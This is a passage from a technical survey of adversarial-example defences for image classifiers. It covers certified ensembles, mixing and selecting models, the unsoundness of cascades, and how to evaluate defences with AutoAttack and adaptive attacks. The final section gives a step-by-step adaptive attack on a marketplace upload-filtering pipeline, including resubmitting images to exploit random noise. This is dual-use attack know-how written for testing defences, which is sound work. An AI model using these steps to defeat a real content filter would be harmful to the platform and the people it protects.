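The case for ensembles is much weaker when an attacker can already break the individual defences. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked three combined defences with full knowledge of each. The first compares the network's outputs on the original image, a version with fewer colours and a blurred version, and rejects the image if the outputs differ too much. The second combines a general classifier with specialists trained on subsets of the labels. The third runs three unrelated detectors and rejects an image if any of them flags it.

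He and colleagues measured the average l2 change that their attacks needed:

| Combined defence | Test set | No defence | Strongest component | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer colours and blurring | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Fewer colours and blurring | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specialists | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | Not reported | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | Not reported | 0.18 |

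The combinations did raise the size of the change, but on CIFAR-10 it stayed too small for a person to notice. (The drop from 0.95 to 0.60 probably reflects a better search, since each figure is only the smallest change the attack found.)

He and his colleagues suspected that the detectors shared weaknesses, and tested this by attacking them one at a time. Examples aimed at the first detector also fooled the second 43% of the time and the third 96%. Examples aimed at the third fooled the first only 21% of the time and the second 18%. But a joint attack got past all three with a change of 0.18, so the low transfer rates gave little protection.

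*ATHENA* (2020) is more hopeful. It trains many classifiers, each on images transformed in a different way, and merges their answers. It argues that two or three transformations cannot stop every type of attack, but a large and varied collection can stop those that a few would miss. This argument is reasonable for standard attacks, but less convincing when the attacker optimises against the merged answer, as He and colleagues did.

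### CEAR

Sadig and colleagues presented CEAR, their certified ensemble, at the Canadian Conference on Artificial Intelligence in May 2026. On CIFAR-10 each ensemble has five 110-layer networks, and the procedure is as follows:

1. Train teacher networks and soften their outputs with temperatures from 2 to 6. The temperature divides the scores before their conversion into probabilities. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 give 87%, 12% and 2% at temperature 1, but 51%, 31% and 19% at temperature 4, which tells a student more about which labels resemble each other.
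2. Train a student on each set of softened outputs, using noisy images. Each student has its own noise level, drawn at random between half and one and a half times a base value.
3. At run time, add faint noise to the input (standard deviation 0.03 on CIFAR-10) to make the students' exact scores harder to reconstruct.
4. Merge the students' probabilities with one of two voting rules.
5. For the certificate, treat the whole ensemble as the base classifier and apply randomised smoothing to it.

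The first voting rule is a weighted average, with weights proportional to each student's certified accuracy on held-out images. The second is the geometric median, the set of probabilities with the smallest total distance to the students' own. Suppose there are two labels, three students give the right one 90%, and two students under attack give it 10%. An equal average is 58%, while the geometric median stays at 90%. (The paper's analysis of running costs describes the second rule as an average of log-probabilities, which is a different calculation, so anyone adopting it should check the code.)

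Sadig and colleagues report these certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0:

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One smoothed network | 42% | 23% | 11% | 6% | 1% |
| SWEEN | 43% | 26% | 16% | 9% | 4% |
| CEAR without varied noise, weighted | 47% | 26% | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| CEAR without varied noise, median | 47% | 27% | 16% | 11% | 5% |
| CEAR, weighted | 47% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 8% |
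| CEAR, median | 46% | 29% | 18% | 12% | 8% |

At radius 1.0, CEAR's whole advantage over SWEEN comes from the varied noise. Without it, distillation and the new voting rules certify 15% or 16%, within a percentage point of SWEEN. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.5, however, the median certifies 51% without varied noise, compared with 46% for SWEEN.

The baselines look weak, however. Horváth and colleagues certified 22.0% of their CIFAR-10 test images with one plainly trained network of the same depth, at the same noise level and radius. That is twice Sadig and colleagues' figure for one network and slightly above the full CEAR ensemble's. A single network with SmoothAdv training reached 32.2%. The varied noise may well help stronger networks too, but these results don't show that it does.

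One entry in the tables is also doubtful. At σ = 0.5, weighted CEAR certifies 5% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 2.0. Every other method scores zero there, and so does CEAR itself on the much easier handwritten digits. Certifying that radius at 99.9% confidence would take a unanimous vote of about 218,000 noisy copies, and the paper does not give the number used.

Weighted CEAR takes 162 seconds for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 33 for one smoothed network and 164 for SWEEN. The fivefold increase over one network is expected with five networks, but these cannot be the times for full certification. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) reports 15 seconds to certify a single CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer network and 100,000 copies. At that speed, 10,000 images would take nearly 42 hours with one network and more than eight days with five. The two papers used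 different graphics cards, but that could not explain a gap of more than 4,000 times.

### The certificate and the attack figure

CEAR's noise is partly meant to obscure gradients. This does not weaken the certificate, because the smoothing proof depends only on each class's share of the vote. The base classifier can be random, as CEAR's is, as long as its noise is drawn independently each time.

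The certificate covers only the smoothed vote, not a single pass through the ensemble with noise of 0.03. Voracek and Hein (2023), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, show that ordinary computer arithmetic breaks assumptions in the certificate's proof. Their corrected procedure runs at about the same speed on quantised input, such as 8-bit images, and gave very similar certificates in their tests.

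The attack results are much weaker evidence. For l-infinity changes of up to 0.03, Sadig and colleagues report that attacks succeeded 46% of the time against weighted CEAR, 60% against SWEEN and 97% against one smoothed network. They attacked the single network directly, but for the ensembles they aimed each attack at one member and counted how often the result fooled the whole ensemble, so the 46% and 97% rates measure different kinds of attack. SWEEN is the fairer comparison, and attacks did transfer less often to CEAR. Little of that advantage seems to come from the varied noise, since the version of CEAR without it, which used the median rule, had a rate of 48%.

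The two-network example shows how misleading such a test can be. An attacker who targets only the first network has to lower the first value by 1 before the ensemble fails, while one who targets the average needs an l-infinity change of only 0.5. Sadig and colleagues do not report an attack on CEAR's merged output that also averages over its random noise.

Their attacks also relied on gradients. They used three of AutoAttack's four components and omitted the gradient-free one, which would have been the most informative test of a defence designed to obscure gradients. The 46% is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Even that figure leaves at most 54% of images correctly classified, about 20 points below RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 network at nearly the same perturbation limit.

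The two sets of results also come from differently configured systems. CEAR's clean accuracy is 81% in the attack test, but 47% at the noise level where it certifies 20% of images at radius 1.0.

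## Mixing, selecting and cascading models without losing the guarantee

Even an ensemble of robust networks usually misclassifies more clean images than one good ordinary network. Engineers therefore also combine a robust model with an accurate one that has little or no robustness. They can average the two models' outputs or use a selector to send each input to one of them. A cascade runs several certified models in turn until one issues a certificate. Averaging and selection can preserve a guarantee, usually with a smaller radius, but a cascade loses it even when every model has a sound certifier.

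### Mixing probabilities

Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, average the class probabilities of a standard network and a robust one:

$$p^{\text{mix}}_i(x)=(1-a)\,p^{\text{std}}_i(x)+a\,p^{\text{rob}}_i(x),\qquad \tfrac12\le a\le1.$$

Here *i* is a label and *a* is the weight on the robust model. Suppose the robust model gives label *y* a higher probability than any other label, by a margin of at least (1 − *a*)/*a*, at every point within distance *r* of the input. Then the mix also answers *y* at every such point. In the worst case, the standard network gives a wrong label *i* a probability of 1 and *y* a probability of 0, so

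$$p^{\text{mix}}_y-p^{\text{mix}}_i\;\ge\;-(1-a)+a\cdot\frac{1-a}{a}\;=\;0.$$

With *a* = 0.8, the robust model needs a margin of 0.25. Suppose it gives "cat" 65% and "dog" 30%, and an attacker has made the standard network completely certain of "dog". The mix gives "cat" 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.52 and "dog" 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 = 0.44, so the answer is still "cat". If the robust model gave 58% and 37%, a margin of only 0.21, "dog" would win by 0.496 to 0.464. (At exactly 0.25 the two labels can tie, so the code should demand slightly more.)

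The required margin cannot be smaller, because the proof makes no assumptions about the standard network. At *a* = 0.5, the robust model would have to assign probability 1 to its predicted class, and below 0.5 no margin is enough.

The proof also shows why Bai and colleagues mix probabilities and not logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the standard network can move the mix by at most 1 − *a*. Logits have no such limit, so if an attacker pushed the standard network's logit for "dog" 50 points above its logit for "cat", that lead would count for 10 points at *a* = 0.8 and outweigh a 12-point lead for "cat" in the robust model, which would count for 9.6. Mixing probabilities also gave a better balance of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack in Bai and colleagues' experiments. They take the logarithm of the mixed probabilities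 before running an attack, because most attacks are designed to take logits and would convert probabilities a second time, which can mask the gradients.

### The radius of the mix

To turn the margin rule into a radius, one needs to know how fast the robust model's margin can shrink. If each of its probabilities has a Lipschitz constant of at most *L*, the margin falls by at most 2*L* per unit of distance. With a margin of *m* on the clean input, the mix therefore has a certified radius of

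$$r=\frac{m-(1-a)/a}{2L}.$$

For randomised smoothing with noise σ, Bai and colleagues use *L* = √(2/π)/σ, which is about 1.60 at σ = 0.5. With a clean margin of 0.7 and *a* = 0.8, the radius is (0.7 − 0.25)/3.19, or about 0.14. For the robust model alone, the same bound gives a radius of about 0.22.

They also derive a tighter formula for smoothed models:

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(a\,p_A\big)-\Phi^{-1}\big(a\,p_B+1-a\big)\Big),$$

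where *p*A and *p*B are the robust model's two highest probabilities. If there are two labels with probabilities of 85% and 15%, the margin is again 0.7, and this formula gives 0.23 for the mix and 0.52 for the robust model alone.

An engineer can do better still by applying the margin rule directly to the smoothing guarantee. A change of length *r* can lower the 85% to no less than Φ(1.036 − *r*/0.5). The margin stays at or above 0.25 as long as this bound is at least 62.5%, which holds up to *r* = 0.36.

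| Calculation at σ = 0.5 | Robust model alone | Mix with *a* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Formula for smoothed models | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Margin rule applied directly | 0.52 | 0.36 |

The certificate covers only inputs that the robust model classifies correctly. When the standard network corrects the robust model's mistake, the mixed model gives the right answer without a guarantee, so the mixed model's certified accuracy cannot exceed the robust model's clean accuracy.

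Reducing the noise is a simpler way to gain clean accuracy than mixing models, and it may work better. On CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues mixed a smoothed model with a standard network that has 97.25% clean accuracy, and compared the mix with a single smoothed model that uses less noise. They chose *a* so that both had the same clean accuracy. Under the Lipschitz bound, the mix certified more images at large radii and fewer at small ones. The single model certified more under the tighter formula, which is the fairer test of smoothed models. The direct calculation might narrow that gap.

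Their radii also come from a plain average over 10,000 noisy copies. A certificate that holds at a stated confidence level would need a lower confidence bound for *p*A and an upper one for *p*B.

### Where the accuracy comes from

Mixing works best when the robust model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Bai and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with an adversarially trained network. Its average margin was 0.768 on attacked images it classified correctly and 0.434 on clean images it misclassified. The standard network had an average margin of 0.982 on the clean images it classified correctly.

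We can use these averages to estimate which weights are useful. The table shows the mix's margin for the right label in two cases. In the first, the image is clean and only the standard network is right. In the second, the image is attacked, only the robust model is right, and the standard network is completely certain of the wrong label.

| Weight *a* | Margin needed for the guarantee | Clean image | Attacked image |
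|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.27 | −0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | +0.13 | +0.06 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −0.15 | +0.41 |

The mix classifies both average cases correctly if *a* is between about 0.57 and 0.69. In the experiments, accuracy under a 20-step attack on the whole mix rose quickly around *a* = 0.5, from near zero to more than 30%, which is about two-thirds of the robust model's accuracy on its own. Clean accuracy fell much more slowly as *a* increased further.

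Those weights make certification difficult because the robust model needs a proven margin of roughly 0.45 to 0.75. Adversarially trained networks often have margins that large under attack, but nobody can prove it. Smoothed models can be certified, but Bai and colleagues suggest that they may have low confidence in their correct answers when the input changes a lot.

A fixed weight is also a compromise, since the standard network is better on clean images and the robust one on most attacked images. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) uses a small additional network to choose the weight *a* for each input. (This adaptive smoothing is unrelated to the randomised-smoothing method of the same name in Dhar and colleagues' comparison.) On CIFAR-100 the system reached 85.21% accuracy on clean images and 38.72% under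 AutoAttack at an l-infinity limit of 8/255.

The additional network gives the attacker a new target, because lowering *a* shifts weight to the standard network. Bai and colleagues therefore trained it against a version of AutoAttack that also tries to lower *a*. They report that it resists the types of attack it was trained on, but this evidence is only empirical. To keep a certificate, the engineer has to enforce a minimum value of *a* in the code. If *a* can never fall below 0.8, a proven margin of 0.25 is enough whatever the additional network does.

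Bai and colleagues also prove that some choice of weights makes the mix correct whenever either model is correct. But the weights in their proof depend on the true label, so the theorem doesn't provide a way to build such a system.

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) keeps *a* fixed and changes the models' confidence instead. It gives the standard network's top label a probability of 100%. For the robust model, it rescales the logits, pushes low values towards zero and raises the rest to a power, so that large margins grow and small ones shrink. The method needs no training. It sets three parameters by searching 512 combinations, using logits saved from one round of attacks on the robust model.

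On CIFAR-100, the mix gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy over its robust component and lost 0.87 points under a version of AutoAttack adapted to the defence. Adaptive smoothing with the same two networks gained 9.99 points and lost 3.95. The benefit was smaller on ImageNet, where clean error fell by 12% in relative terms and error under attack rose by 3%. These gains are empirical, because the robust components had no certificates. The margin rule would still hold for a certified component, but the proof would have to cover its transformed probabilities.

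When the standard network gives one label 100% probability, the mix switches between the two models' answers. It returns the robust model's answer if the robust model gives that answer a probability more than (1 − *a*)/*a* higher than it gives the standard network's answer. Otherwise, it returns the standard network's answer.

### Selecting one model for each input

Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, make the switch explicit. Their architecture, ACE, has a certified network, an accurate "core" network and a selector *S* that outputs 1 or 0:

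$$F(x)=S(x)\,F_{\text{certified}}(x)+\big(1-S(x)\big)\,F_{\text{core}}(x).$$

The selector needs a certificate too. Suppose the certified network labels an image "cat" with a radius of 0.5. An attacker changes the image by 0.1, which makes the selector choose the core network, and the core network labels the image "dog". The certified network would still label it "cat", but the system now returns the core network's label.

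Suppose the certified network is proven to answer "cat" within a radius of 0.5, and the selector is proven to keep choosing that network within 0.3. The system then answers "cat" anywhere within 0.3, but between 0.3 and 0.5 the selector may switch to the core network. The system's proven radius is therefore the smaller of the two. If the selector chooses the core network for the original input, the proven radius is zero, because nothing has been proven about that network's answers to nearby inputs.

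On CIFAR-10, ACE reached 90.1% clean accuracy and 27.5% certified accuracy at an l-infinity limit of 2/255. At the same limit, the later student network by Melis and colleagues has about 11 points less clean accuracy but more than twice the certified accuracy.

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, extend the idea to larger networks with ACES, which applies randomised smoothing to both the selector and the certified network. The system processes an image as follows:

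1. Run the usual smoothing certification on both the selector and the certified network, which gives a lower confidence limit for each vote share. Each limit gets half the permitted error probability, 0.05% out of 0.1%.
2. If the selector chooses the certified network and both limits exceed one half, return that network's label. The radius is σΦ⁻¹(*p*), where *p* is the lower of the two limits.
3. If the selector chooses the core network with enough confidence, return the core network's label for the original image, with radius 0.
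4. If the selector's vote is too close to call, return the label on which the two networks agree, with radius 0. If they disagree, abstain.

At σ = 0.5, limits of 0.90 for the selector and 0.95 for the certified network correspond to radii of 0.64 and 0.82, so the system certifies the smaller radius, 0.64. Splitting the error probability between the two limits matters because the certificate is wrong if either limit is wrong.

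A simple selector can use the entropy of the certified network's output, which measures how uncertain the prediction is on a scale from 0 to 1. If the entropy is at or below a threshold θ, the selector chooses the certified network. Raising θ sends more images to that network, and an engineer can adjust θ without retraining anything. Horváth and colleagues found that this entropy-based selector worked better than a separate selection network.

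These are their ImageNet results at σ = 0.5. The last column gives the share of images for which the selector provably keeps choosing the certified network within radius 1.0.

| Threshold θ | Clean accuracy | Certified, l2 0.5 | Certified, l2 1.0 | Selector certified, l2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (core network only) | 83.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 32.6% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 0.2 | 75.4% | 41.2% | 35.8% | 47.8% |
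| 0.3 | 68.8% | 44.4% | 39.2% | 62.8% |
| 1 (certified network only) | 57.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% | 100% |

With 500 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about two points, much smaller than the differences here. At θ = 0.1, the system gains 22.8 points of clean accuracy over the certified network alone and loses 14.0 points of certified accuracy at radius 1.0. The selector accounts for most of that loss, because its own certificate reaches radius 1.0 for only 31.8% of images.

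Selection also makes it practical to use more noise. The most accurate single smoothed network trained with the same method had 63.6% clean accuracy and certified nothing at radius 2.0. An ACES system built on a network with σ = 1.0 had 66.8% clean accuracy and certified 22.6% at that radius.

The 80.0% does not measure accuracy under attack. The core network is an undefended EfficientNet, so true robust accuracy at radius 1.0 is probably not far above 28.2%.

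An adversarially trained core network would be the natural remedy. The proof would still hold, because ACES places no conditions on the core. RobustBench's leading ImageNet model is about five points less accurate on clean images than the EfficientNet, but it could provide some resistance on images without a certificate. An engineer would have to measure that resistance by attacking the whole system, because an attacker can also try to change which network the selector chooses.

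Recent work applies the same ideas to other kinds of choice:

- *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) moves beyond a single noise level for all inputs, and also routes images among several ready-made classifiers. (It is not the dual smoothing that splits an image in two.) Better classifiers gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness. Whenever the noise level or the classifier depends on the input, the proof has to show that the choice stays constant nearby.
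- *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) returns to mixing. It joins a standard and a robust mixture-of-experts model, a type of network that routes each input through specialised sub-networks. It keeps the robust model's weight at 0.5 or more and derives a certified radius, which shrinks when the experts have large Lipschitz constants.
- *CertMoE* (2026) addresses certification for mixture-of-experts language models, using a form of smoothing that takes the routing into account.

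### Why cascades fail

A cascade resembles selection but seems to need less computation. It runs several certified models in a fixed order and returns the first certified answer with its certificate. If no model can certify its answer, the cascade returns the last model's answer without a certificate. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the certificates a cascade returns are unsound.

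Two models are enough for a counterexample. Suppose each input is a single number and each certificate covers a radius of 1. Model 1 outputs "cat" below −0.5 and "dog" above it. Model 2 outputs "cat" below 1.2 and "dog" above it. For each model, its certifier issues a certificate exactly when the input is at least 1 away from that model's boundary, so both certifiers are sound.

| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 | Cascade |
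|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "dog", not certified (0.5 from its boundary) | "cat", certified (1.2 away) | "cat", certified |
| 0.8 | "dog", certified (1.3 away) | "cat", not certified (0.4 away) | "dog", certified |

The two inputs are only 0.8 apart, yet the cascade certifies different answers for them at a radius of 1. Neither model has broken its own guarantee. Model 1 made no promise at 0, and model 2 still answers "cat" at 0.8, as it promised. The cascade fails because it uses model 1's certifier as a selector, and nobody has proved that the certifier's decision stays the same nearby. (HyCAS's rule for combining its two certificates fails for a similar reason.)

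Mangal and colleagues turned the counterexample into an attack. It targets each model that disagrees with the cascade's answer on the original input, searching within the permitted radius for an input where that model can certify its answer and no earlier model can. Models that agree with the cascade are not worth targeting this way, because a model that certified a different label at a nearby input would also have to give that label on the original input. The last model is an exception, because the cascade uses its answer even without a certificate.

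They ran the attack on cascades of two to seven networks that Wong and colleagues had trained in 2018:

| Test set and limit | Best single model, certified | Cascade, claimed certified | Claims broken by the attack | Cascade, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, l-infinity 0.1 | 95.5% | 96.3% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| Digits, l-infinity 0.3 | 56.2% | 65.4% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Digits, l2 1.58 | 43.5% | 75.6% | 44.7% | 43.5% |
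| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 2/255 | 52.7% | 64.9% | 10.5% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 20.6% | 28.3% | 16.0% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 36/255 | 50.3% | 58.7% | 2.7% | 57.2% |

Mangal and colleagues report that adversarial examples existed for up to 88% of the inputs that a cascade had classified correctly and certified. In the first row of their results, accuracy fell to 11%, compared with the claimed 96% (97% in their abstract).

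The damage was much smaller on CIFAR-10. Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always below the best single model's certified accuracy, but this is true of only seven of their 15 cascades, and all seven classify handwritten digits. The comparison is also biased towards the cascades, because the attack used a fast approximation to the certifiers. When they used the real certifiers to attack one of the digit cascades, its accuracy under attack fell from 7.7% to 4.9%. Even a cascade that lost only 2.7% of its claims has no valid certificates, because nobody can tell which claims a better attack would break.

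### Sound ways to combine certified models

Averaged ensembles avoid the problem because designers such as Sadig and colleagues certify the merged model as a whole. This requires either access to the models' scores or many extra runs. Mangal and colleagues also give a sound rule that needs only each model's predicted label and its certifier's yes-or-no result.

Each model has a fixed weight, and the weights add up to 1. The ensemble returns the label with the most weight behind it. Write *C*(*y*) for the total weight of models that vote for *y* with a certificate, and *U* for the total weight of all models without one, whatever their vote. The ensemble certifies *y* if, for every other label *j*,

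$$C(y)\;>\;U+C(j).$$

Suppose an attacker moves the input by no more than the certified radius. Every model that certified *y* still votes for *y*, so *y* has at least *C*(*y*) votes. Label *j* can have at most its own certified votes plus every uncertified vote, or *U* + *C*(*j*), so *y* still wins.

Suppose three of five equally weighted models certify "cat", one certifies "dog" and one has no certificate. Then *C*(cat) is 0.6 and *U* + *C*(dog) is 0.4, so the ensemble certifies "cat". In the two-model example with equal weights, both sides of this comparison are 0.5 at each input, so the ensemble correctly gives no certificate.

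Voting can in principle certify more images than any of the individual models. In an example from Mangal and colleagues, three models each certify 50 of 100 images, and two of the three certify each of the first 75, so the vote certifies 75.

In practice, voting did not help. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best of three small networks trained from different random seeds certified 46.4% of images, while an equal vote certified 43.5% and a vote with learned weights certified 42.4%, because the networks were too similar. Wong and colleagues trained each later network only on the images that the earlier ones could not certify, which made their networks too different. An equal vote among one set of these networks certified just 18.6% of images, and the learned vote gave more than 99% of the weight to a single network.

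One can also repair a cascade by treating it as a selector with a radius of its own. Suppose the system uses model 1 whenever model 1's certified radius *R*₁ is at least τ, and model 2 otherwise. In a Lipschitz network with the usual margin-based certificate, *R*₁ cannot change by more than the distance the input moves. The selector's decision is therefore constant within |*R*₁ − τ|, and the system's radius is

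$$R=\begin{cases}R_1-\tau & \text{if } R_1\ge\tau,\\ \min(\tau-R_1,\;R_2) & \text{if } R_1<\tau.\end{cases}$$

In the counterexample, τ is 1. At input 0, *R*₁ is 0.5 and *R*₂ is 1.2, so the correct radius is 0.5, but the cascade claims 1. At input 0.8, *R*₁ is 1.3 and the correct radius is 0.3. Both correct radii match the distance to 0.5, where the cascade changes its answer. The repair is sound, but it gives almost no radius to images with *R*₁ close to τ, whichever model answers.

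### A checklist for a new combination

1. Write out the function that the deployed system computes, with every selector, threshold, fallback and source of noise. The certificate has to cover that function and not just one of its components.
2. List every internal choice that depends on the input, such as which model to use, how much weight to give it, how much noise to add, or whether a certifier succeeded. Prove that each choice stays the same, or within stated limits, throughout the ball.
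3. Set the system's radius to the smallest one on which the proof relies. Report a radius of zero wherever an uncertified model can decide the answer.
4. Check that all the radii use the same norm and the same pixel scale.
5. Add up the error probabilities of all the sampled certificates. Two certificates at 99.9% confidence guarantee only 99.8% together.
6. Check each component's certifier, both the proof and the code. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) found soundness faults in the design and the implementation of earlier certifiers. Its own certifier comes with a computer-checked proof.
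7. Search for two inputs within the certified radius of each other that receive different answers. Start with inputs on which the components disagree, and attack the selector as well as the models. If the certificates rely on sampling, repeat the test with fresh noise to rule out a chance error.
8. Compare the combination with its best single component, and with a single model tuned to the same clean accuracy, on the same images.

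## Testing the combined defence

The team has to freeze the system before testing, because an adaptive attack, as Athalye and colleagues define it, comes after the designers have completely specified the defence. If the team later changes a threshold or voting rule, it needs a new attack. A sensible order of tests starts with general ones that take little effort and moves to specific ones that take more. The team starts with a standard suite of attacks, then attacks the whole pipeline with a purpose-built method, then tries attacks that use no gradients. It compares the results with the certificates throughout.

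### The standard suite

AutoAttack is the usual starting point because it has no settings to tune. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any one of them succeeds.

| Component | How it searches | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy loss | PGD that chooses its own step size | Defences that looked strong because someone chose a poor step size |
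| Targeted APGD with DLR loss | The same, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn | Networks whose extreme scores make the usual gradient vanish |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that reaches a wrong label | Some cases of gradient masking |
| Square Attack | Random changes, up to 5,000 queries, no gradients | Networks with misleading or missing gradients |

APGD starts with a step size of twice the attack limit. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stalled.

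The second loss, the DLR loss, deals with a numerical problem. Suppose a network gives three labels scores of 10, 5 and 0. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the network's answers, but the top label's probability then rounds to exactly 1, and in single-precision arithmetic the cross-entropy gradient becomes zero. The DLR loss divides the gap between the top two scores by the gap between the first and third and negates the result, which gives −0.5 both before and after the multiplication.

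Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published deterministic models. For all but one, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and by more than 30 for eight. The table shows accuracy for four CIFAR-10 networks at an l-infinity limit of about 8/255, with each defence listed by its first author.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Original claim |
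|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry (adversarial training) | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Pang | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Chan | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Xiao | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

Every component except the DLR attack fails badly on at least one of these networks. A team that ran only the first attack on Pang's network would have reported 89% robust accuracy for a model with no robustness.

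Randomised defences need a modified attack suite. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and dropped FAB, because it stops at the decision boundary, where a small random variation can undo the attack. Under the modified suite, all nine randomised models they tried were less accurate than claimed, seven of them by more than 10 points.

### An adaptive attack on the whole pipeline

Most of the techniques for this stage come from a 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues, who examined defences that relied on gradient masking and traced the masking to three causes.

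Some defences contain a step with no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns a brightness of 0.66 into the string 1111110000, which stays the same under a tiny change of brightness. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under their own attack. Athalye and colleagues ran the encoding normally in the forward direction, but used a smooth ramp in its place when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. (Using the stand-in in both directions works much worse, because the attacker is then attacking a different model.)

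Other defences are random, so the gradient for one draw is a poor guide to the gradient for the next. One resized and padded each image at random. Its designers attacked a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and said that attacking a larger set was computationally impossible. Averaging the gradient over fresh random draws reduced accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

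The third cause is a long internal loop, such as an optimisation that cleans the image, which makes gradients explode or vanish. The attacker can again use a stand-in, or search only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still circumvented all 13 defences they examined from leading conferences, using only known tools. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

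A standard attack suite can greatly overestimate a network's robustness, as it did with Xiao's. The network's defence, k-WTA, keeps only the largest values in each layer, so tiny changes to the input make the scores jump. AutoAttack, the standard suite, left it with 18.50% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained k-WTA network with a claimed accuracy of 50.0%. They averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step, and reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

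Averaging over random noise does not help an attack that has the wrong objective. One detector rejected images whose scores shifted too much under noise, and its designers had already tried attacking it with averaging. However, standard PGD makes the network abnormally confident in the wrong label, which the detector could detect. Tramèr and colleagues instead matched the scores of an ordinary image from another class, and averaged that objective over the noise. The network misclassified every adversarial image, and the detector flagged none of them.

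Faulty evaluations have continued. Jung and Szyller cite a 2024 case in which Carlini broke a defence called Sabre by fixing one line of its code. Of the 2026 designs described earlier, CEAR was tested without the gradient-free attack, and HyCAS was tested with its internal noise held fixed.

For a pipeline like the marketplace's, an adaptive attack could proceed as follows:

1. Write the whole system as one function, from the uploaded file to "accepted", "refused" or "sent to staff".
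2. Run every step normally in the forward direction. In the backward direction, treat compression and rounding as if they did nothing, and replace the majority vote with the average probability over the noisy copies.
3. Average the gradient over fresh noise. Double the number of draws until accuracy stops falling.
4. Choose an objective that rises only when the attack gets closer to its goal. If a selector chooses between two models, fooling the weak model achieves nothing unless the selector also picks it.
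5. Attack the weakest-looking component alone as well. Tramèr and colleagues found that simple attacks on one or two components often beat complicated ones.
6. Submit the finished image to the real pipeline up to 500 times, the attacker's daily limit, because each upload draws fresh noise.

Tramèr and colleagues found a system that failed the last step without any real attack. It drew too few random samples, so it misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, and an attacker could simply resubmit an image until the system got it wrong.

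### Gradient-free attacks and larger budgets

Square Attack needs the model's scores. Decision-based attacks need only the final label, and given enough queries they can match gradient attacks. Transfer attacks are easy to run but weak. Tramèr and colleagues report that even the best usually succeed less than half the time, so they can seldom disprove a claimed accuracy below about 50%.

The team should also repeat its best attacks with more steps and more random restarts until accuracy levels off. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps. The team should not stop earlier just because the attack is slow, since a defence that takes twice as long to attack is no more robust.

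A recent black-box method comes with a proof that it will succeed. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, train a small surrogate network to imitate the target near one image and attack the surrogate. If the result doesn't fool the target, they add it to the surrogate's training data with the target's label, shrink the search region by a factor *t*, and repeat. If *r* is the initial search radius, *G* limits the surrogate's gradient and *c* is its minimum confidence on the training data, the method succeeds after about

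$$\frac{\ln(rG/c)}{\ln(1/t)}$$

rounds. With their values of *r* = 0.125 and *t* = 0.99, and an illustrative *G*/*c* of 100, that is about 250 rounds, each of which retrains the surrogate.

The proof assumes that the surrogate can always be fooled inside the shrinking region. The region eventually becomes too small for a surrogate with a limited gradient to change its answer there, so the method must have fooled the target before that point. This assumption does not hold for a robust image. The method can therefore prove that an image is vulnerable, but its failure to fool the target does not prove that the image is robust.

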